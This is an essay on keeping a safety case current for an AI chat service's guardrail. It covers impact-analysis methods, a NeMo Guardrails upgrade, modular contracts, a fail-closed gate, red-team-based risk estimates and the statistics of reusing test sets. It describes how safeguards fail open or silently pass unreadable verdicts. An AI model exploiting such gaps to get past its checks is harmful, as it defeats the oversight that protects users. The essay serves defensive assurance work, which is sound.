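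A more selective method uses traceability links, which connect each part of the system to the claims and evidence that depend on it. Kokaly and colleagues published such an algorithm for car software in 2017, and *Towards Certified Analysis of Software Product Line Safety Cases* (Shahin, Kokaly and Chechik, 2021) defines it exactly. The algorithm's inputs are the safety case, the links, models of the system before and after the change, and a list of the parts that engineers added, deleted or modified.

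The algorithm first works out which other parts of the system the change could involve. It follows the links from all these parts to the safety case, then follows the dependencies within the case. It gives each element of the case one of three labels. "Revise" means the element's wording may have to change because it refers to something that engineers have deleted. "Recheck" means the wording can stay but may no longer be true. Everything else is labelled "reuse".

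Shahin and colleagues demonstrate this on a system that warns drivers who drift out of their lane. When the code for visual warnings changes, the algorithm marks two claims and three items of evidence "recheck". The general alarm code has no direct links to the safety case, but when it changes, the algorithm still finds three claims and four items of evidence by going through the visual and audio warnings.

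Shahin and colleagues also extended the algorithm to families of products that share parts, and used the proof checker Lean to prove that the extended version gives the same answers as running the original on each product. This would help a company that runs one guardrail in several services. But the proof does not show that the links are complete, and if nobody recorded a link, the algorithm can wrongly mark a claim "reuse".

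In *Grand Challenges of Traceability*, a collection by Antoniol, Cleland-Huang and colleagues (2017), Kokaly says that the method cannot handle added elements because it cannot automatically discover their links to the safety case. It would miss an addition like LiteLLM's fail-open setting of April 2026, because the setting would have had no link to C4 on the day it was added. Kokaly also proposes recording on each link which kinds of change matter, so that renaming a component does not trigger a recheck.

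The third method is meant to check whether the evidence still holds. Cheng, Doan and colleagues developed it for a driverless factory vehicle that uses a camera to decide when to brake (*Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance*, 2022). Such a vehicle may be safe in one factory but not in another with narrower corridors. The method's input is a safety case in which engineers have expressed each assumption and item of evidence as a logical formula or a measurement, and attached tags such as "braking distance".

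The vehicle's case assumes that false alarms are harmless. Cheng and colleagues turn this assumption into a formula: anything that stays at least its own braking distance behind the vehicle will not hit it when it stops because the camera sees an object that isn't there. When something changes, an engineer searches the database for the relevant tags, and the software puts the new values into the matching formulas. It then highlights in red any evidence that has become invalid.

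If all the evidence is still valid after a change, the engineer updates the stored values and closes the task. If some is no longer valid, the team tries to restore it, for example by collecting more data. If the change does not fit the argument at all, people have to restructure the case.

The chat service could use this for its blocking threshold. Suppose the guardrail gives each request a harm score and blocks requests that score 0.80 or more, and the company wants to raise the threshold to 0.85. A search for the tag "threshold" finds the C2 test. If the company kept the 3,000 scores, the software can count how many fall between 0.80 and 0.85 without anyone running a new test. Each of those would become a miss. This works only while the model that produced the scores stays the same.

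The method misses evidence that is untagged or badly tagged, and claims that can't be written as formulas. Cheng and colleagues concede in a footnote that the argument may have gaps, so a team may want to repeat some tests even when every formula holds. They built a research prototype, which they consider most suitable for early development.

*Safety Case Maintenance*, by Cârlan, Gallina and Soima, reviews work from 2000 to 2020 and identifies 26 approaches to keeping safety cases up to date. Fifteen of them find only the elements of the argument that a change affects directly. Most mark elements that turn out to be fine. None deals with changed assumptions about the environment, so engineers have to check by hand every part of the argument that depends on those assumptions. This is a serious gap for an AI safeguard, because the assumption that test requests resemble what users send can become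 false as soon as attackers find a new trick.

### NeMo Guardrails 0.24.0 and the four claims

Suppose the chat service's guardrail consists of the company's own checks, running on an older version of NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails library, and the company now wants to upgrade to 0.24.0. Three changes in that release bear on the case:

| Change in 0.24.0 | C1: every request goes through the guardrail | C2: miss rate at most 0.1% | C3: policy covers every harm | C4: fails closed |
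|---|---|---|---|---|
| No parameter for turning results into decisions | Recheck that each check still delivers a verdict | Retest after rewriting the checks | Recheck harms whose action is to rewrite text | Retest with a check that crashes |
| Unreadable replies no longer count as passes | Recheck whether October's records include unread replies | October result mostly stands | No impact | October claim may have been false |
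| An error replaces a silent pass when a check cannot run | Recheck if the router uses this interface | Update the test script and rerun it | No impact | Retest how the router handles the error |

NVIDIA's *Rail Outcomes* explains that the parameter in the first row, output_mapping, specified how to convert a check's result into a decision. This result could be a score, or a True that meant either "safe" or "harmful". Each check now has to return an explicit decision to allow, block or transform the text.

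A check that still uses the old parameter stops with an error, so engineers will notice it. Checks that relied on the default conversion are more worrying. They never used the parameter, so they will not trigger that error, but the library no longer converts a plain True or a number into a decision. Unless other code acts on its result, such a check could run on every request and block nothing, and the records behind C1 would still list it.

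Rewriting the checks can also introduce errors. An engineer who confuses the two meanings of True will build a check that blocks harmless requests and allows harmful ones. Thresholds now belong inside each check, and NVIDIA's example blocks scores below 0.7 because a high score there means safe, whereas in the chat service it means harmful. Anyone who copied the example without adapting it would change the threshold and reverse the comparison. A new C2 test would catch either error quickly.

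The risk to C3 is less obvious. A transform decision, such as removing personal details from an answer, has no effect when the service streams the answer piece by piece. If the policy file assigns "transform" to one of the 12 harms, the company's script will find an action for that harm and report that C3 holds, even though streamed answers go out unaltered.

The other two changes are fixes, so they may affect claims about October as well as November. NVIDIA lists the parsing fix with changes to IORails, a faster engine for running checks, so the fix may not apply to the library's older engine. According to NVIDIA, companies had to switch IORails on in version 0.21.0, and the library went back to the older engine if IORails did not support a configuration. The settings alone therefore don't show which engine the chat service used in October, and its operators have to look for a record of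 what the library did.

If it was IORails, C4 may have been false in October, even though every result in the test report was correct. In the test, engineers corrupted the guardrail's replies to the router, and the router refused all 400 requests. But the parsing fault was in a connection the test did not cover, inside the guardrail, where the library reads the safety model's replies. If the library could not read a reply, it recorded a successful check, and the router received a normal verdict.

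C2 is less affected. All of its test requests were harmful, so a reply that the library could not read would have let a harmful request through, and the company would have counted a miss. It counted no misses in 3,000 requests, so the fault did not occur during the test unless some other check blocked the same requests. The fault could still occur in live traffic that differs from the test requests, such as much longer messages.

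The fault would also have made a test on harmless requests misleading. The right verdict on a harmless request is to allow it, so each unreadable reply would have counted as correct. If the company had also claimed that its guardrail rarely blocks innocent users, that claim would have looked better supported than it was, and the upgrade might reveal a higher rate of refusals.

A related fix does affect C2. IORails now distinguishes a block under the policy from a check that failed to run. If the October report counted both as blocks, some of the 3,000 successes could have been crashes. Nothing harmful got through in those cases, but a crash during an overloaded test run is no evidence that the guardrail would recognise the same request under normal load.

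The last row concerns /v1/checks, an interface that runs the checks on a message without asking the main model for an answer. It used to report a pass when the requested checks could not run on the messages supplied, as could happen if someone asked for a check of the model's answer but supplied only the user's question. It now returns an error. NVIDIA's *Running Checks with Guardrails*, which documents a similar interface in a related product, recommends using that interface to test a configuration before deployment and to audit answers afterwards. A false pass from such an interface can therefore become evidence in the assurance case. As with the parsing fault, a test on harmful requests would expose this fault, but an audit that expects most answers to be fine could miss it for months.

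The same interface no longer accepts a configuration sent with the request. A test script that used to send one now has to name a configuration on the server, or it gets the server's default. An engineer who just deletes the lines that sent the configuration could get a clean C2 result for a configuration that the chat service does not use.

None of the three automated methods would have handled this release well. A version check would mark the C2 and C4 tests only if their manifests, or the guardrail's own manifest, listed the library. Link-following would need a link from the parsing code to C4, and a search by tags would need somebody to think of searching for "parsing". Even then, these methods would mark C4 for a recheck under the new version but would not show that it might have been false under the old one. The closest match is Kelly and McDermid's flawed timing tool, where the new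 information was about the evidence and the reactor had not changed. Their procedure can handle this if somebody recognises the challenge in step 1. That person would have to read the list of fixes as carefully as the list of breaking changes, because NVIDIA put the parsing fix under "Documentation and Behavior Fixes".

### What engineers say about the work

Few studies have looked at how engineers do this in practice, and the two main ones are a decade old. Borg and colleagues interviewed 14 engineers in Sweden and India at one company whose industrial control systems have more than a million lines of code. Before submitting a change, developers there answer 12 questions on a form, including which documents to modify and which tests to run.

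The engineers spent an estimated 50 to 100 hours a year on impact analysis, or about one analysis a week at one to two hours each. One engineer said the average analysis took five minutes and three others said it took one to two days, partly because the engineers disagreed about where the analysis ended and ordinary debugging began.

The release notes for LiteLLM 1.100.0, one component of the chat service, began with seven potentially disruptive changes. At one to two hours each, analysing them would take roughly 7 to 14 hours for that component in one week. It could easily take longer, because the engineers in the study were analysing their own changes to software they knew, while a customer has to work from the vendor's notes.

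The engineers had more trouble working out which requirements, documents and tests a change affected, and finding anything among the many documents, than they had with source code. The most common general complaint was about motivation, as some did not see why they had to do this work. One engineer worried that nobody could confirm the answers: "I cannot evaluate it. I am the judge."

De la Vara and colleagues ran a much larger survey, with 97 valid responses from 28 countries and 16 industries. They recruited volunteers, so the sample may not be typical. Of the 73 who answered about changes to safety cases, 41 said they analysed the effects entirely by hand. For changes to source code, 23 of 73 said the same. The share was higher for assumptions and operating conditions than for any other type of document, at 49 of 72, even though mistakes about assumptions had contributed to accidents such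 as the loss of Ariane 5.

Half of the 90 respondents to a question about difficulties said they lacked adequate tools in most or all of their projects. But better tools may not be enough. The survey found almost no relationship between how automated the work was and how often people complained about their tools, and experienced engineers reported nearly as many difficulties as new ones.

The survey also gives some reason to doubt that engineers keep safety cases up to date. Of 73 respondents, 21 said that changes elsewhere had never affected a safety case, or had done so in only a few projects. De la Vara and colleagues offer harmless explanations, such as the changes coming before the case was written, but they also say companies may be changing the system without updating the case. I expect some of both, but we cannot distinguish them using a survey.

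There is better evidence that traceability links help with programming. In the collection by Antoniol and colleagues, Patrick Mäder reports an experiment in which 71 people made changes to unfamiliar software, with links for half of the tasks. With links, they worked 24% faster on average and produced 50% more correct solutions. But the tasks were to change code, and Mäder says the benefit for impact analysis still needs study.

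### Links that end at a neural network

Links are most useful when a change has limited reach. The parsing fix in NeMo Guardrails affects only requests where the safety model's reply is unreadable, and an engineer can work out what happens to them by reading the code. Retraining a classifier, by contrast, might change the score of any request.

Markus Borg, Cristofer Englund and Boris Durán describe this problem for self-driving cars in the same collection. If a car must stop for pedestrians and a neural network recognises them, it is unclear what that requirement should be linked to. They suggest linking it to ordinary safety software around the network, a simplified model of the network that people can understand, or the examples that developers used to train and test it. Their short 2017 position paper presents these options as directions for research.

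For a guardrail, linking claims to the surrounding software works well for C1 and C4, which depend mostly on that software, but helps little with C2. Linking C2 to training examples would show, for example, that the vendor had added 5,000 new jailbreaks. But training on new attacks can make a model worse at detecting old ones, so the affected requests may look nothing like the added examples. A guardrail that reads the written policy has the same problem even without retraining, because editing the fraud rule may also change its verdicts on other harms.

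When the chat service moves from guardrail 4.2 to 4.4, all three methods can correctly identify that C2 is in doubt, but the company could have guessed that from the version number. The methods can't show whether the miss rate rose or fell, or for which of the 12 harms, because the links represent the new classifier only as a single modified part with one connection to C2. To learn how its decisions differ, someone has to send it requests.

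## Structuring the argument so that less of it has to be redone

A retrained guardrail always needs a new test, but how much else needs rechecking that week depends on the structure of the assurance case. If the argument that the system fails closed mentions guardrail 4.2, or uses a figure from its test report, replacing the guardrail means rechecking that argument too.

### Modules and contracts

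Aircraft engineers faced this problem when they began running several applications on shared computers and rearranging them during an aircraft's life. Writing a safety case for every possible arrangement would have been far too expensive, but writing one for a single arrangement would have lost the benefit of being able to change it. *Concepts and Principles of Compositional Safety Case Construction* (Kelly, 2001) proposed dividing the case into modules that roughly match the parts of the system.

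Each module has its own claims, evidence and context, and an interface that lists what it guarantees to other modules and what it needs from them. Where a guarantee in one module meets a need in another, engineers record a contract that names the modules, pairs up the claims, and lists the context and evidence they have checked for consistency. They can then rewrite one module without reopening the others, as long as the contract still holds.

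Kelly's example is an aircraft case with 14 modules. If engineers modify one application, they update its module and leave the other 13 alone, as long as the module's interface stays the same. If they add an application, they write one new module and update two. Some changes affect far more modules. A new way of managing memory, for example, could affect almost all of them, because it could let applications interfere with each other in new ways.

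The Industrial Avionics Working Group, a consortium of BAE Systems and four other companies, wrote a modular safety case for the mission computer software of a real aircraft. The UK Ministry of Defence funded the trial, which carried little risk because the project continued with a conventional safety case in parallel. *The Who, Where, How, Why and When of Modular and Incremental Certification* (Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues, 2007) describes the trial.

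The motive was cost, as the member companies had found that the price of recertifying a change depended on the size of the whole system and, for many changes, approached or exceeded the price of the original certification. They wanted the price to depend on the size of the change instead. That would also reduce the need to save up changes and certify them in batches, which a company with weekly releases can hardly do.

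The trial showed that engineers could build a modular case for this kind of system, but it did not measure any savings. Fenn and colleagues describe lower cost as a goal, and they were still developing their method for recertifying only the affected parts. Kelly's 13 untouched modules come from a worked example, so they don't measure savings either. The reasoning for expecting savings is plausible, but the evidence is thin for a method that takes considerable work to set up.

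Fenn and colleagues list five things that make modules worthwhile: predictable changes, reusable parts, a design that separates cleanly, cooperative vendors, and a large, complex system. The chat service does well on the first, since the company knows its guardrail will keep changing. It does badly on size, because its case has only four main claims, which may be few enough to recheck in full.

Frequent change could still make it worth structuring the argument to limit rework. In one month the chat service had seven version changes, two of them to the guardrail. The company would have to run the 3,000-request test behind C2 seven times if every change reopened the whole case, but twice if only guardrail changes reopened C2.

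Companies in other industries want something similar. Steghöfer, Knauss and colleagues (2019), in *Challenges of Scaled Agile for Safety-Critical Systems*, held a focus group with two experts from carmakers and one from a medical device company. All of their organisations wanted to be able to prove compliance at any point in development, instead of assembling the argument just before an audit. Steghöfer and colleagues suggest modular safety cases as one possible solution.

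### A contract for the guardrail

The Working Group later turned its method into an eight-step process. *Facilitating the Maintenance of Safety Cases*, by Jaradat, Bate and Punnekkat, applies this process to the fuel gauge of a Scania truck and lists each guarantee in a table with its dependencies. For instance, the software that estimates the fuel level is guaranteed to supply a figure if the sensor reading arrives, the output port is available and the software is correctly configured. The low-fuel warning depends on that figure.

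A contract for the chat service's guardrail could take the same form:

| Guarantee | Conditions | Claims that use it |
|---|---|---|
| G1: the guardrail wrongly allows at most 0.1% of requests for listed harms | Adults write in English; harm list edition 3 applies; the router sends the user's whole message and nothing else; the blocking threshold is 0.80 or lower | C2 |
| G2: every reply is a block, a "no action", a modified text or an error | The router uses the agreed interface | C1, C4 |
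| G3: the guardrail never permits a request unless every required check has run and given a readable result | No setting allows requests through after an error | C1, C4 |

With the contract written down, an engineer can compare each release with it:

| Change | Effect on the contract | Work needed |
|---|---|---|
| The router retries a failed model provider less often | Intact | None for the guardrail |
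| The vendor makes the guardrail faster without changing its decisions | Intact, if the vendor is right | A short test of verdicts and errors |
| The router starts to send the system prompt with the user's message | Voids a condition of G1 | Repeat the miss-rate test with system prompts |
| The vendor retrains the guardrail | Leaves G1 without evidence | Repeat the miss-rate test |
| An administrator lets requests through after errors | Voids G3 | Reverse the setting, or withdraw C4 |
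| The company adopts a new harm list | Voids G1 and affects the policy file's module | Agree a new contract and test against it |

In version 1.103.0, LiteLLM made a change like the third one. The extra text might only cause more refusals, but it might also make the guardrail miss a harmful sentence, which the October test did not cover. A change to the policy file would not affect G1 if the guardrail is a classifier with fixed categories. If the guardrail takes the policy text as input, as gpt-oss-safeguard does, any edit to that text would require a new test.

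The contract mostly protects the other modules. When the vendor retrains the guardrail, the wording of G1 doesn't change and the replies still have the right format, so the contract appears intact. The company should therefore treat G1 as unsupported for each retrained version until it has tested that version.

Contracts also work less well when a change crosses the boundary between modules. In the Scania example, engineers plan to add a display of how far the truck can drive before it runs out of fuel. To make room for it, they merge the low-fuel warning into the software that estimates the fuel level. Although the engineers had predicted this change, it removes one of the five modules and affects parts of two others. Jaradat and colleagues leave the fuel-estimation module off their list of affected elements, even though that software now handles the warning. They also complain that the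 Working Group's guidance contains little on how to analyse a change's impact.

### Limits instead of version numbers

The wording of a guarantee affects how long it lasts. Kelly recommends stating the limit that other modules can accept rather than the result the author would like. Suppose a larger test had put guardrail 4.2's miss rate at 0.02%, and the author had written that figure into the contract. If guardrail 4.4 had a miss rate of 0.06%, it would break the contract even though the service still met its limit of 0.1%. Kelly also recommends stating the goal rather than the method. "The service refuses any request without a verdict" can stay in place through several router changes, while "router 2.8 has its fail-open setting turned off" has to be rewritten when router 2.8 is replaced.

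Conditions should be as wide as the evidence allows. Kelly compares this to a mains adaptor qualified for 110 to 250 volts, which works in more countries than one with a narrower range. The contract's condition "0.80 or lower" follows this advice without requiring extra tests, because with the same model, a lower threshold blocks everything that 0.80 blocked. It will also refuse more innocent users, but G1 doesn't cover that. Widening the language condition to include French, however, would require tests in French.

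*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 112 studies, describes the related idea of "envelope-constrained" claims, under which a system is safe while it operates within tested limits and must move to a safe state when it leaves them. Such a claim requires a way to detect when the system has left those limits. A router can easily check that the threshold is 0.80 or that a reply took less than two seconds, but it can't count the harmful requests that the guardrail wrongly allowed, because it relies on the guardrail to recognise them.

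So limits can replace version numbers almost entirely in C1 and C4, where software can check them on every request. C2 still needs a version number, which is probably best kept in the record of the evidence. The 0.1% limit would then be in the claim, and the guardrail version that met it would be in the test report.

### A small gate around the changing parts

A company can also make a claim last longer by basing it on software that rarely changes. Fenn and colleagues suggest a version of this for bought-in components, in which the supplier of the custom software around the component writes a "wrapper argument" that limits the component's effects on the rest of the case.

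For the chat service, the wrapper could be a short program, called the gate, between the router and the model provider. The gate holds the only key to the provider. It sends each message to the guardrail, waits up to two seconds, and forwards the message only if the guardrail replies with "no action" or a modified text. It refuses the request if the guardrail blocks the message, fails with an error, sends a garbled reply or doesn't reply in time.

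C4 then depends on the gate. Turning on a fail-open setting in the router can no longer make C4 false, and a new router version requires another outage test only if it changes how the router connects to the gate. The gate also supports C1, since no request can reach the model by another path. Steghöfer and colleagues point out that two existing agile methods for safety-critical software treat the whole product as critical, which adds cost for parts that aren't critical. The company can reserve its strictest reviews for the gate, a program that an engineer could read in an afternoon.

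The gate cannot check whether a verdict is correct, so it provides little support for C2. It would also have missed the parsing fault in older versions of NeMo Guardrails, because the guardrail would have sent the gate a normal "no action". To catch that fault, the company would need a similar program inside the guardrail, around the safety model.

The gate could catch some cruder failures by sending the guardrail a known harmful request every minute and stopping all traffic if the guardrail allows it. This would quickly reveal a guardrail that runs on every request without blocking anything, but it would not detect a rise in the miss rate from 0.1% to 0.3%.

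With a gate like this, the chat service goes down whenever the guardrail does. If the vendor adds a fourth verdict, such as "warn", the gate will refuse any request that gets that verdict until someone updates the gate. Managers will probably ask for exceptions, and each exception changes the gate, which was the one program that was supposed to stay the same.

### Comparing each version with the last

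The company could also argue that each new guardrail is no worse than the previous one. This is attractive because engineers can run both versions on the same requests and study only the differences. But no test can show that two miss rates are exactly equal, so the argument must allow some tolerance, and small increases within that tolerance can add up over many releases.

Suppose guardrail 4.2 has a true miss rate of 0.05%, and the company accepts a new version if its miss rate is at most 1.1 times that of its predecessor. If every release uses the full tolerance, each one correctly passes its comparison, but the miss rate after n releases is 0.05% × 1.1^n. After seven releases it is 0.097%, and after eight it is 0.107%, which is above the service's limit. After a year of weekly releases it would be about 7%.

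Some real versions would improve, but their gains might not offset the losses from others. If users keep complaining about refusals and the vendor keeps loosening the guardrail in response, most releases could make it weaker.

The simplest remedy is to compare every version with the same reference version. If the company always compares with guardrail 4.2, a tolerance of 10% keeps the miss rate at or below 0.055%, however many releases follow. The company has to keep 4.2 usable and run it on new attacks as they appear, which may be impossible if a vendor hosts it and retires it.

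The reference version also needs evidence that its miss rate is far enough below the limit to leave room for a tolerance. The October test doesn't provide this, because it supports "at most 0.1%" and hardly anything lower. If guardrail 4.2's true miss rate were 0.1%, a version 10% worse would break the limit. To make room for that tolerance, the company would have had to test about 3,300 requests without a miss, and more to allow for uncertainty in the comparison itself. Similarly, the top claim allows one harmful request in 1,000 to get through, and C2 uses up that whole allowance, so even a few requests that bypass the guardrail could make the top claim false while C2 remains true.

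Lee and colleagues found that many of the comparative claims they reviewed did not specify how well the baseline system had been assured or how much failure was acceptable in total.

In Lee and colleagues' own case study, a government process for assessing tenders replaced one of two human reviewers with an AI model. On 200 synthetic tenders, the AI and human pair had an inconsistency rate of 2.8%, compared with 3.0% for two humans. Lee and colleagues conclude that the new process is no worse, which is a fair reading, although a gap of 0.2 points is less than one tender in 200. But they set the acceptance threshold at 5%, so a rate of 4.9% would also have passed, even though it is more than 60% higher than the human rate. If the department had then used that result as the baseline for its next model, the process would have started to drift in the same way as the guardrail.

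### Claims about the product and claims about the process

An assurance case can make claims about a product, such as "Guardrail 4.4 misses at most 0.1% of requests for listed harms", or about a process, such as "Every guardrail version we release has passed these checks". The process claim can keep the same wording for years, and each release adds a record to its evidence.

There is a good argument for process claims besides convenience. Feakins and colleagues argue that aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, not because the aircraft don't crash in tests. A test of 3,000 requests covers a tiny share of what users might send. The company can learn something about the rest from evidence about how the vendor chose its training data, or whether anybody checked if the software had become worse at handling old attacks.

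A process also builds a track record. After 50 releases, the company would know how many bad versions its checks had stopped and how many its users had discovered instead. A guardrail in service for a week or two can't provide that kind of evidence.

The obvious objection is that a good process can ship a bad version. LiteLLM 1.100.0 spent a week as a release candidate and still ran out of memory at a large customer. Lee and colleagues give an example of an argument open to this objection: a system follows the company's safety framework, and no system that follows the framework poses unacceptable risk. An auditor can check the first statement against records, but the conclusion depends almost entirely on the second, which records of compliance do not support.

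Defenders of process claims can reply that the checks should include the product limit. Suppose a guardrail is released only if it catches all of 3,000 fresh, randomly drawn harmful requests. A version with a true miss rate of 0.5% would pass less than once in a million attempts. The company can then infer a lot about each version it releases from the process claim.

The checks are less reliable for versions just over the limit, which would pass about 5% of the time. If the vendor delivered such a version every week for a year, the chance that at least one would pass is about 93%. The claim should therefore include the checks' error rate and how quickly the company can detect and withdraw a bad version.

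This reply works for failures that the checks measure, but not for LiteLLM's memory fault, which appeared only when two other things went wrong at once. A process claim is still useful, and some industries certify processes, but the chat service also needs C2 for the version its users are talking to now.

### Two published designs for systems that keep changing

Lee and colleagues combine several of these ideas in their continuous-evolution pattern, a reusable outline for systems that developers keep updating. Its top claim is "AI system X remains acceptably safe after update U". To support that claim, the case's author needs a formal procedure for making changes, a comparison with the previous version or another system, live safety measurements that stay within limits the company set in advance, and an audit trail showing that someone revalidated and approved the updated case.

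The standard for the comparison, "no statistically significant degradation", is weak because a small test will often miss a real loss. Comparing each version with the previous one also allows small losses to build up. The limits on live measurements could catch that drift, but only if the company measures the right thing, and a guardrail's misses are hard to see in live traffic.

Of the 112 studies in the review, at most 10% linked claims to live monitoring and to governance actions, such as withdrawing a version. Without that link, a monitoring system can detect a problem and nobody may realise that a claim in the safety case has become false. The review covers published research up to August 2025, including some older work that isn't about AI, so companies' private safety cases may be better or worse.

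*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* deals with even faster change. Its hypothetical developer retrains the AI assistant and its classifiers every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks. A test of one version would be out of date the next day, so a red team keeps attacking the system during deployment, and a mathematical model turns the results into an estimate of risk. The developer commits to improving the safeguards or restricting access within a month if the estimate is heading above the limit.

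The paper justifies the month by simulating a jailbreak that suddenly makes all the safeguards useless. With its example numbers, risk takes three months to exceed the limit, because an unskilled attacker needs a long time to carry out such large-scale harm. This is a clever way to handle change, because an update that ruins the safeguards should be no worse than having none. The simulation therefore covers bad updates that nobody has thought of, as long as the developer notices in time. The paper concedes that the month is arbitrary.

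The case is less convincing when it claims that the safeguards in the test are a conservative stand-in for the real ones. The developer patches the test system after every three successful harmful requests or every 24 hours, but patches the real system only every 24 hours. Faster patching should make the test system harder to beat, which makes the real safeguards look stronger than they are. The paper's answer is that experts think an unskilled attacker would gain nothing from more than three such requests a day, so the claim depends on their judgement.

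Another claim is that the safeguards will stay in place or improve. The evidence is the developer's commitments and the view that no outsider is likely to be both willing and able to remove the safeguards. Neither addresses the possibility that daily retraining makes a classifier worse. The red team might notice the decline, but the author could support the claim more directly by comparing each day's version with a fixed reference.

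The chat service can't use the one-month period. Every harmful request that gets through counts toward the limit in its top claim, so a bad guardrail could exceed that limit on its first day. The company has to catch a bad version before release or very soon afterwards.

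## How far earlier test results support a new version

The most direct way to catch a bad guardrail before release is to repeat October's test on it. In that test, the guardrail missed none of 3,000 harmful requests, which supported C2, the claim that it misses at most 0.1% of requests for listed harms. Whether the company has to repeat the full test every week depends on how strongly the earlier results support each new version.

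### The size of a single test

Suppose the guardrail's true miss rate is p, and the company draws n harmful requests independently and at random from those the service will face. The guardrail blocks each one with probability 1 − p, so it blocks all of them with probability (1 − p)^n. The company wants any guardrail over the limit to have at most a 5% chance of passing. The ones most likely to slip through are barely over it, so it is enough to work with a miss rate of 0.001:

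0.999^n ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999, which is 2.9957 / 0.0010005, or 2,994.2. Rounding up, the company needs 2,995 requests, five fewer than it sent in the October test.

The resulting "95% confidence" means that software over the limit would have at most a 5% chance of passing every test, as Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*. People often misread it as a 95% chance that a guardrail that passed is within the limit, but that chance also depends on how common bad versions are. Suppose a vendor's good versions miss 0.01% of harmful requests and its bad ones miss just over 0.1%. If one version in ten is bad, fewer than 1% of the versions that pass will be bad, but if nine in ten are bad, about 38% of those that pass will be.

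The test also fails many good guardrails. One with a miss rate of 0.01%, a tenth of the limit, passes only 74% of the time (0.9999^2,995). The company could allow one miss if it raised the test to about 4,740 requests, and that guardrail would then pass 92% of the time. But it has to choose this rule in advance. If it extends the test only after seeing a miss in the first 2,995 requests, bad versions are more likely to pass.

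### A year of weekly releases

A 5% risk per release adds up to about 93% over a year if every weekly version is just over the limit. The simplest way to limit the risk for the whole year is the union bound, a rule that the chance of at least one of several events is no more than the sum of their separate chances. To keep the total at 5%, the company can allow each of the 52 releases one fifty-second of that, or about 0.096%:

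0.999^n ≤ 0.05 / 52

This gives n ≥ ln 1,040 / 0.0010005, or 6,943.5, so each release needs 6,944 requests with no misses, for a total of 361,088 requests over 52 releases. The allowed risk per release has fallen by a factor of 52, but the test has only slightly more than doubled in size, because it grows with the logarithm of the risk's reciprocal. The union bound adds only 25 requests per release compared with an exact calculation, which would require 6,919 if the company assumed that the 52 tests were independent.

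The main problem is the annual total of 361,088 requests. Someone has to find or write them, and just confirming that they are harmful would take about 500 hours at five seconds each.

### Using the same requests again

The union bound does not require the 52 tests to be independent. The company could therefore use the same 6,944 requests for all 52 releases, as long as the results did not influence later versions.

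That condition is hard to maintain. If a developer keeps changing a version and resubmitting it until it passes, the version that passes may only suit the particular requests in that test set. Reusing a test set this way makes its results weaker evidence, even if the developer never sees any of the requests.

*Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that tracks this wear. Continuous integration means automatically testing every change (called a commit) that developers submit. The user specifies a condition, such as "the new model is at least two points more accurate than the old one", and how reliable the verdict must be. The system calculates how many labelled examples the test set needs and raises an alarm when developers have used the set too often. The user then supplies a new set and can give the old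 one to the developers.

The basic calculation uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of n independent results is likely to be from the true value. For a tolerance ε and a permitted error probability δ, it requires

n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

Measuring one model's accuracy to within one percentage point, with an error probability δ of 0.01%, requires about 46,000 test examples. For 32 models whose developers never see the results, ease.ml/ci divides δ by 32, as in the union bound, and needs about 63,000 examples. If the developers learn after each test whether the model passed, it divides δ by 2^32 and needs about 157,000.

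The large divisor covers all the versions a developer might have submitted. After one result there are two possible next versions, one for a pass and one for a failure. After two results there are four. Only one of these sequences of results occurs, but the test set determines which one, so the calculation has to allow for all of them. This assumes the developer's next version depends only on the starting model and the earlier results.

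The same reasoning applies to C2. With 52 releases and pass-or-fail feedback, the company needs 0.999^n ≤ 0.05 / 2^52, so it needs at least 39,020 requests. Each further release adds only about 693.

| Test for C2, with no misses allowed | Requests needed | Chance that a guardrail with a 0.01% miss rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| One release | 2,995 | 74% |
| 52 releases, new requests each time | 6,944 per release, 361,088 in all | 50% per release |
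| 52 releases, same requests, developers never learn the results | 6,944 in all | 50% |
| 52 releases, same requests, developers learn "pass" or "fail" | 39,020 in all | 2% |

The 39,020 requests are far fewer than 361,088, but almost no real guardrail would block all of them, so the company would have to allow some misses and use a larger set.

If the company buys its guardrail from a vendor with thousands of customers, the vendor may never hear about the results, and the same 6,944 requests could be enough for the whole year. But if the guardrail runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor receives every test request and may train on them. A customer who finds a miss will also want to report it so that the vendor can fix it. The report gives the vendor much more information than "fail" would, so the company should at least replace the reported requests. If the company chooses later requests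 with those results in mind, the original calculation no longer applies.

Renggli and colleagues offer a compromise in which developers see their results, but the user replaces the test set as soon as a version passes. Until then the developers have heard only "fail", so 32 tests allow only 32 possible sequences of results. This suits a team that rarely meets its target, but a guardrail that passes most weeks would need a new test set just as often.

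*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that works better when versions pass often. It was developed for medical software, where new test data can be hard to collect. The developer divides the permitted risk among the possible histories in advance, giving more to the likely ones. When a version passes, its share of the risk moves to later tests. A developer who is certain that every version will pass can give the whole 5% to the first test and carry it forward after each pass.

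For C2, that would mean using the same 2,995 requests all year. If a bad version arrives, it has at most a 5% chance of passing, and if it fails, testing on that set stops. A good version can fail too. After any failure, no permitted risk is left, so the company needs a new set. A more cautious plan would keep some of the 5% for releases after a failure.

Feng and colleagues also use the fact that successive versions tend to make similar mistakes, so their chances of a false pass overlap. In their experiments, the methods kept false approvals within the limit and approved substantially more good modifications than earlier approaches.

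### Labelling only the decisions that changed

Hoeffding's inequality is too loose for a limit as low as 0.1%. It would require about 1.5 million requests to measure a miss rate to within 0.1 percentage points at 95% confidence, because it has to hold for any miss rate, including 50%, where random variation is much larger.

Renggli and colleagues reduce the number of labels needed by comparing the new version with the old one. If two models give the same answer in 90% of cases, any difference in accuracy must come from the other 10%. A program can find those cases without labels, so people need to label only those. When at most 10% of answers differ, comparing the two models' accuracy to within one percentage point takes 2,188 labels per commit, or about three hours' work at five seconds per label.

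"Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci" reports a trial on eight successive models from a 2019 competition to recognise emotions in messages. The basic method would have needed 44,268 labelled examples, but the organisers had published only 5,509. Because no two submissions gave different predictions on more than 10% of messages, those examples were enough to compare the models to within about two percentage points, which is still 20 times the chat service's limit.

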